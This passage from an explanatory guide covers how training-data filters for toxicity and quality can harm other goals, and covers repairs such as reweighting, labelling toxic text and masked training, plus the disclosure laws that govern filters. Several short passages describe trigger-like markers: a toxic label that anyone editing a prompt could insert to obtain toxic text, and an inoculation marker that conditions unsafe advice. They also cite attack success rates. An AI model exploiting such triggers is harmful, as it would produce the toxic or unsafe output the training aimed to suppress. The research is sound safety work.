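The four datasets are still worth making for a smaller model. The sample should be small enough that the model repeats it as often as the full-size model will repeat the real data. Running two model sizes and two learning rates shows whether the result depends on those choices. Magnusson and colleagues found that a partly trained model predicts large-model results as well as a smaller, fully trained one that used the same amount of compute, so the team can stop some runs early. About one decision in five may still be wrong. Small models can also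 understate the damage, which grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

**Continued pretraining.** A team with an existing model can train copies of it a little longer on each of the four datasets. If the original model was trained on unfiltered text, its training already included what the filter would remove, so this test will probably understate the loss. To avoid that problem, the team can start from a model trained on filtered data, train one copy on some of the removed text and another on the same amount of random text from the pool, and compare how much each recovers. A larger recovery with the removed text is good evidence that this text is needed for the goal, but the size of the recovery can mislead because text may have a larger effect at the end of training than earlier. The result may also depend on whether the team measures prediction error or correct answers,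 as the experiments on hazardous knowledge suggest.

**Data attribution** methods estimate how much each document contributed to a model's performance without retraining the model. A common version calculates *a*, from the formula for a single training step, for each document and the goal. If the documents a filter removed have a higher average *a* for abuse detection than those it kept, the filter is probably harming detection. But this calculation ignores the curvature term, which can reverse a ranking at normal learning rates, and it describes the model at only one moment in training. Adding up the scores also counts ten near-identical documents as ten times as useful as one. Attribution is therefore better for choosing which removed documents to test first than for measuring the loss. To test the highest-scoring ones, the team can swap them for an equal amount of random text in a second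 copy of the filtered data, then train a small model on each copy.

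## Repairing a mismatch and recording what a filter is for

A filter that harms one goal often still serves another, so dropping it may only move the loss elsewhere. A team has at least five other options:

| Repair | What it can fix | What it can't fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | A filter that is too strict or too loose | A score that works against the goal | Test runs at each new threshold |
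| Use separate data for each goal | Two uses that need opposite kinds of text | A use that nobody listed | More training and more models to maintain |
| Combine several scores | A score that overlooks something the goal needs | An error that all the scores share | More labelling and scoring |
| Reweight the surviving documents | A group's reduced share of the data | Kinds of text that the filter removed entirely | Repeated documents |
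| Label unwanted text and keep it | The loss of what that text could teach | Deliberate misuse of the label | Scoring the whole pool, and more complicated training |

Albalak and colleagues describe a filter as giving each document a count of 0 or 1, and data mixing as allowing any whole number. The first three repairs change which documents get a 1, reweighting changes how large the count is, and labelling changes the document itself.

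### Moving the threshold or splitting the data

A looser threshold helps when results on the goal rise and then fall as the filter score increases. It can't help the charity, because its educational filter moves results on science questions and helpline messages in opposite directions at every threshold.

The right threshold also depends on which mistakes a team can undo later. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 OpenAI post, explains how the company filtered violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, its text-to-image model. OpenAI set its thresholds to catch nearly all such images, reasoning that it could always teach a model new things later but would struggle to make it forget. The filters therefore removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule. This reasoning is less convincing for toxic text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*,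 strict filtering made models worse at detecting toxicity, and fine-tuning didn't restore that ability.

Using separate training data for each use can resolve a conflict between them. The charity could train a model for pupils on filtered text and a model for the helpline on unfiltered text. Sharing one pretrained model and separating only the fine-tuning data is much cheaper, but it works only if the pretraining data include what both uses need.

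A single training run can need two selections. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents and also trained their models to predict a sample of them badly, using a different threshold for each step. A borderline page may contain enough medicine to be worth removing without being a good example of what the model should be bad at. At 113 million parameters, the second step alone made medical knowledge harder to restore, but using both steps gave a better trade-off with general ability. Classifier errors still affect both steps. For example, a medical page that the classifier misses stays in ordinary training.

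### Combining several scores

A second score can help where no threshold can. Suppose the charity also scores pages for informality. This score is unrelated to educational quality and to usefulness for science questions, but has a correlation of 0.4 with usefulness for sorting messages. The charity adds *w* times the informality score to the educational score, with both measured in standard deviations. The combined score's correlations with the two goals are

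science questions: 0.3 ÷ √(1 + *w*²)

helpline messages: (0.4*w* − 0.2) ÷ √(1 + *w*²)

If the scores and goals are jointly normal and the charity keeps the top 10% of pages, the average values shift as follows, in standard deviations:

| Weight on informality, *w* | Science questions | Helpline messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.53 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | +0.47 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +0.37 | +0.25 |

Giving informality half the weight of educational quality removes the predicted harm to the helpline and only slightly reduces the gain on science questions. The charity would still have to test the result, because selecting pages by combined scores can produce a worse model. In He and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on the pages with the highest average of four scores did worse than one trained on a random sample.

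A team that uses two classifiers for the same kind of harm has to decide what to do when the classifiers disagree. Maini and colleagues took the higher of two harm scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible. Suppose each classifier misses 20% of toxic pages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Removing every page that either one flags would miss 4% of toxic pages but lose 9.75% of harmless ones. Removing only the pages that both flag would miss 36% of toxic pages and lose 0.25% of harmless ones. Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, so the benefit of combining them is usually smaller. If both misclassify text in a dialect as abuse, either rule will remove it.

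Scoring a page's subject separately from its intent may be more useful. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) labels each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm, so a team can keep pages that discuss a harm and remove pages that are themselves harmful. It still makes errors on difficult pages. Most of its false positives resembled "reporting" pages, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of judging intent.

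### Reweighting what survived

If a filter keeps a smaller share of one group's documents than of the rest, a team can make the survivors count for more. The weight that restores the group's original share is

weight = retention rate of the other documents ÷ retention rate of the group

At Dodge and colleagues' rates for African American English, this is 93.8% ÷ 58% = 1.62. During training, the team can multiply the loss on each of these documents by 1.62, or repeat them so that each appears 1.62 times on average. In the earlier example, the 116 dialect documents that passed the word list then count as 188, and the dialect again makes up 2% of the data.

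The total can be right while the contents are wrong. Suppose the dialect's original 200 documents were 120 forum posts and 80 sets of song lyrics, and the word list removed all the lyrics:

| Kind of document | Before the filter | After the filter | After weighting | Needed to restore its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 120 | 116 | 188 | 113 |
| Song lyrics | 80 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Whole dialect | 200 | 116 | 188 | 188 |

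Weighting cannot restore the lyrics, because the filter left none in the data. The forum posts, which the filter hardly touched, now count for two-thirds more than they should. A team should calculate retention rates for the different kinds of text within a group before choosing a weight. If a rate is close to zero, the team needs to put some of the removed documents back.

Large weights also mean more repetition. After three independent filters with these retention rates, the weight would be 4.2, so the model would see 39 documents about four times each and learn less than it would from 165 different ones. A larger weight increases the effect of mistakes in identifying the group as well. Reweighting C4 by the dialect classifier's labels, for example, would give the model more spam.

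### How OpenAI corrected a shift in DALL·E 2

OpenAI discovered a side effect of its image filters by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on filtered images and the other on unfiltered images. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered images produced more men than women, and the one trained on filtered images produced almost exclusively men.

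OpenAI suggested two causes. The dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later repeated both explanations.

OpenAI measured the shift across the whole dataset by counting selected words in the image captions before and after filtering. The filters had used only the images, so the captions provided a separate way to identify what had been removed. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. The count took only a few minutes on OpenAI's computing cluster, even with hundreds of millions of images.

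OpenAI then calculated a weight for each surviving image without choosing any groups by hand:

1. It drew images at random from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, treating the two as equally likely sources.
2. It trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset.
3. It gave each surviving image the weight P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image). A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

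This weight estimates how common images of that kind are in the unfiltered data relative to the filtered data, using Bayes' rule in the same way as for quality classifiers. Multiplying by it should undo the filter's effect on their share of the data.

The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. Every surviving image is in both datasets. If the filters remove 5% of the images, each survivor's share of the filtered data is 1/0.95 times its share of the original. A perfect classifier would give every survivor the same weight, 0.95, which changes nothing. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but couldn't reproduce the filters' decisions, so survivors that resembled the removed images received higher weights. As in the dialect example, the method can't help if nothing similar survived.

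Filtering had lowered the frequency of "woman" by 8.5% relative to "man", and reweighting cut the gap to about 2%. One word ended up 1% below its original frequency and the other 1% above, but the post changes the order of the words partway through, so it is unclear which was which. Reweighting also shrank the shift for most of the other words that OpenAI checked.

These figures describe the training data, not the pictures a model produces after training on it. OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights and reports, without giving numbers, that its pictures then matched the unfiltered model's much more closely on the prompts where OpenAI had found bias. Reweighting was meant only to undo the filters' effects. It wasn't meant to correct bias already in the unfiltered model, which produced more pictures of men than women as chief executives.

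### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

Labelling keeps unwanted text in the training data but marks it as unwanted. In an early test at NVIDIA, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used Perspective to score 2,000-token passages for toxicity. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before most passages that scored at least 0.5, and a matching non-toxic label before most that scored below 0.1. About 4% of all passages got a toxic label and 31% a non-toxic one. When generating text with the trained model, they put the non-toxic label before the prompt.

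They compared this with an ordinary filter that replaced the toxic passages with harmless ones. Across four sets of models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, labelling cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 by 61%, while the filter cut it by 17%. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%.

Most of that benefit depended on the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction was only about 7%, which is 54 percentage points smaller and less than the filter achieved. This labelling therefore suits a developer that controls every prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone else who can edit the prompt could insert the toxic label and get toxic text.

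The experiment gives only weak evidence that labelling protects toxicity detection. Compared with a model trained on the original data, the filtered models did 2.5% better on detection tests and the labelled models 1.3% better. At the largest model size, labelling gave a slightly larger gain than filtering, 12.7% against 11.5%. Replacing the removed passages may have helped the filtered models. In a separate test, the team removed 2.5% of documents without replacing them, and detection got 8% worse.

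Li and colleagues included the same kind of label in their experiment with 4chan posts. It cut the average toxicity score on Toxigen from 41.4 to 19.0, but on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.2 to 30.1. It also raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.60 to 2.73, perhaps because inserting thousands of artificial sentences distorts the language the model learns. Their model trained on 10% toxic text, with weak steering, did better on all three measures. They didn't test labels and steering together.

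A label can also go inside the text. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. As the model generates text, their system looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against a model trained on the marker during pretraining, and about 30% of the time against one trained on it only during fine-tuning.

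Maini and colleagues also tested the project's other changes one at a time, again after the mathematics fine-tuning. Training only on the safest text raised the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten unsafe pages lowered it to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding lessons about why some content is harmful lowered it to 20.0%. They argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the safest text was also a smaller and narrower selection, which could also explain the increase, and they didn't compare it with a random selection of the same size.

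### Letting a model read text without learning to write it

Labels teach a model to produce unwanted text and then rely on a signal to prevent it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid teaching it at all. Their method leaves toxic sentences in the document, so the model reads them, but trains it to predict only the harmless text around them:

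loss = −Σ log *p*(token | everything before it), summed over harmless tokens only

To predict a calm reply to an insult, the model has to interpret the insult to some degree. A stricter version also adds −log(1 − *p*) for each toxic token, a penalty that grows with *p*, the probability the model assigns to that token.

The experiment continued training a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit discussions with toxic passages. Both versions of the method led to better toxicity detection and much less toxic output than ordinary training on the same text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve detection, so familiarity with Reddit can't explain the result. The advantage remained after instruction tuning. Each method had three runs, and Perspective, which scored the output, was not the classifier that chose the toxic sentences.

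The method has drawbacks. The stricter version made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts than the milder one did (a perplexity of 17.9 against 17.1), and the classifier's false alarms do more damage under it. In a second experiment, the team trained models on facts about invented authors without training them to produce the authors' names. The milder version gave a name in 4% of answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training, but it also lost some knowledge, with 21% of answers fully correct against 28%.

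Rathi and Radford's masking works in the same way, yet it removed most of a model's medical knowledge. The difference may be how much related text remains. A harmless reply carries information about the insult before it, but a medical article with every medical phrase masked leaves the model little to learn from. The detection tests also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, which is easier than answering an exam question. Nobody has yet tested the method over a full pretraining run or against deliberate attacks.

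A more recent experiment applies labelling to fine-tuning data with both good and bad qualities. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a marker and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave unsafely wherever the marker appears. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the marker present. Some versions of this advice also had a harmless style, such as being written in German.

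When they tested the model without the marker, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but hadn't read the documents. On broader tests of harmful behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The harmless styles still carried over. However, the result didn't hold reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the fine-tuning prompts brought some of the bad behaviour back. A much simpler method reduced risky advice more: instructing the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, then dropping the instruction afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their method isn't ready for developers to rely on.

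### What developers have to disclose

These repairs help only people who know what a filter was for. Developers now disclose less about their filters than they once did, and even a detailed report can describe them only briefly. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Reflection filtered out sexual content and personal data to reduce risks, but gives no classifier, threshold or retention rate.

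California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring a statement of purpose. Developers of generative AI must publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, "including the intended purpose of those efforts", according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. An earlier version would have required a description of the cleaning as well as its purpose, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the enacted wording, a developer could write that it filtered its data "to improve quality and safety" without saying what the filter is unsuitable for. The law also exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*.

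The law's future depends partly on the courts. Elon Musk's company xAI argued that the law violates free speech, but a federal judge found in March that the company hadn't shown it was likely to win (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI has appealed. The appeals court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). CAIDP, a group that supports the law, reports in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply.

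The European Union's requirement is narrower on this point. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template's section on data processing covers how a provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and, in general terms, what it did to avoid or remove illegal content. Providers don't have to state the purpose, threshold or retention rate of a quality or toxicity filter, though they may. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The Act as adopted allows fines from August 2026 and gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

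### A one-page filter record

A team can record much more than either law requires, and mostly for its own benefit. Maini and colleagues propose a "data safety report card" for every new dataset, showing how safety scores are distributed and how often harmful phrases from 14 categories appear. That describes the data. A filter record describes the decision, so that a later team can tell whether the filter suits a new use. Here is one for the charity's toxicity filter, with invented figures:

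| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Estimated probability that a passage contains insults, threats or obscenity |
| Instrument | The charity's own classifier, version 2, trained on 20,000 labelled web passages; saved copy and 500 scored examples attached |
| Threshold | Remove a page if any passage scores 0.7 or more |
| Intended goal | Fewer answers to pupils that human raters judge toxic |
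| Unsuitable uses | Recognising abuse in helpline messages; moderating comments; studying dialects |
| Retention rates | All pages: 86%. African American English, confirmed by speakers: 71% (95% interval 68–74%, 1,000 pages). News reports about violence: 62% (58–66%, 500 pages) |
| Result for the intended goal | Toxic answers per 1,000: 21 with a random cut of the same size, 14 with the filter |
| Control results for abuse recognition | Full data 84.0%, random cut 83.4%, filtered data 81.9%; six seeds each, after identical fine-tuning |
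| Repairs | Helpline model trained separately on unfiltered data. Weight of 1.21 for the dialect on trial; it can't restore kinds of text that the filter removed entirely |
| Removed pages | Stored with their scores, with access limited to the data team |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the classifier, the web crawl or the intended use changes |

The charity should base the list of "unsuitable uses" on test results where possible. The helpline is on the list because of the control results for abuse recognition. If the charity hasn't tested a use, it should record that use as untested.

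Saving the classifier matters because a threshold can't be interpreted without the exact version that produced the scores, as Perspective's updates showed. Storing the removed pages, where the law allows it, matters just as much, because the charity can rescore them and put some back if it later needs news reports about violence.
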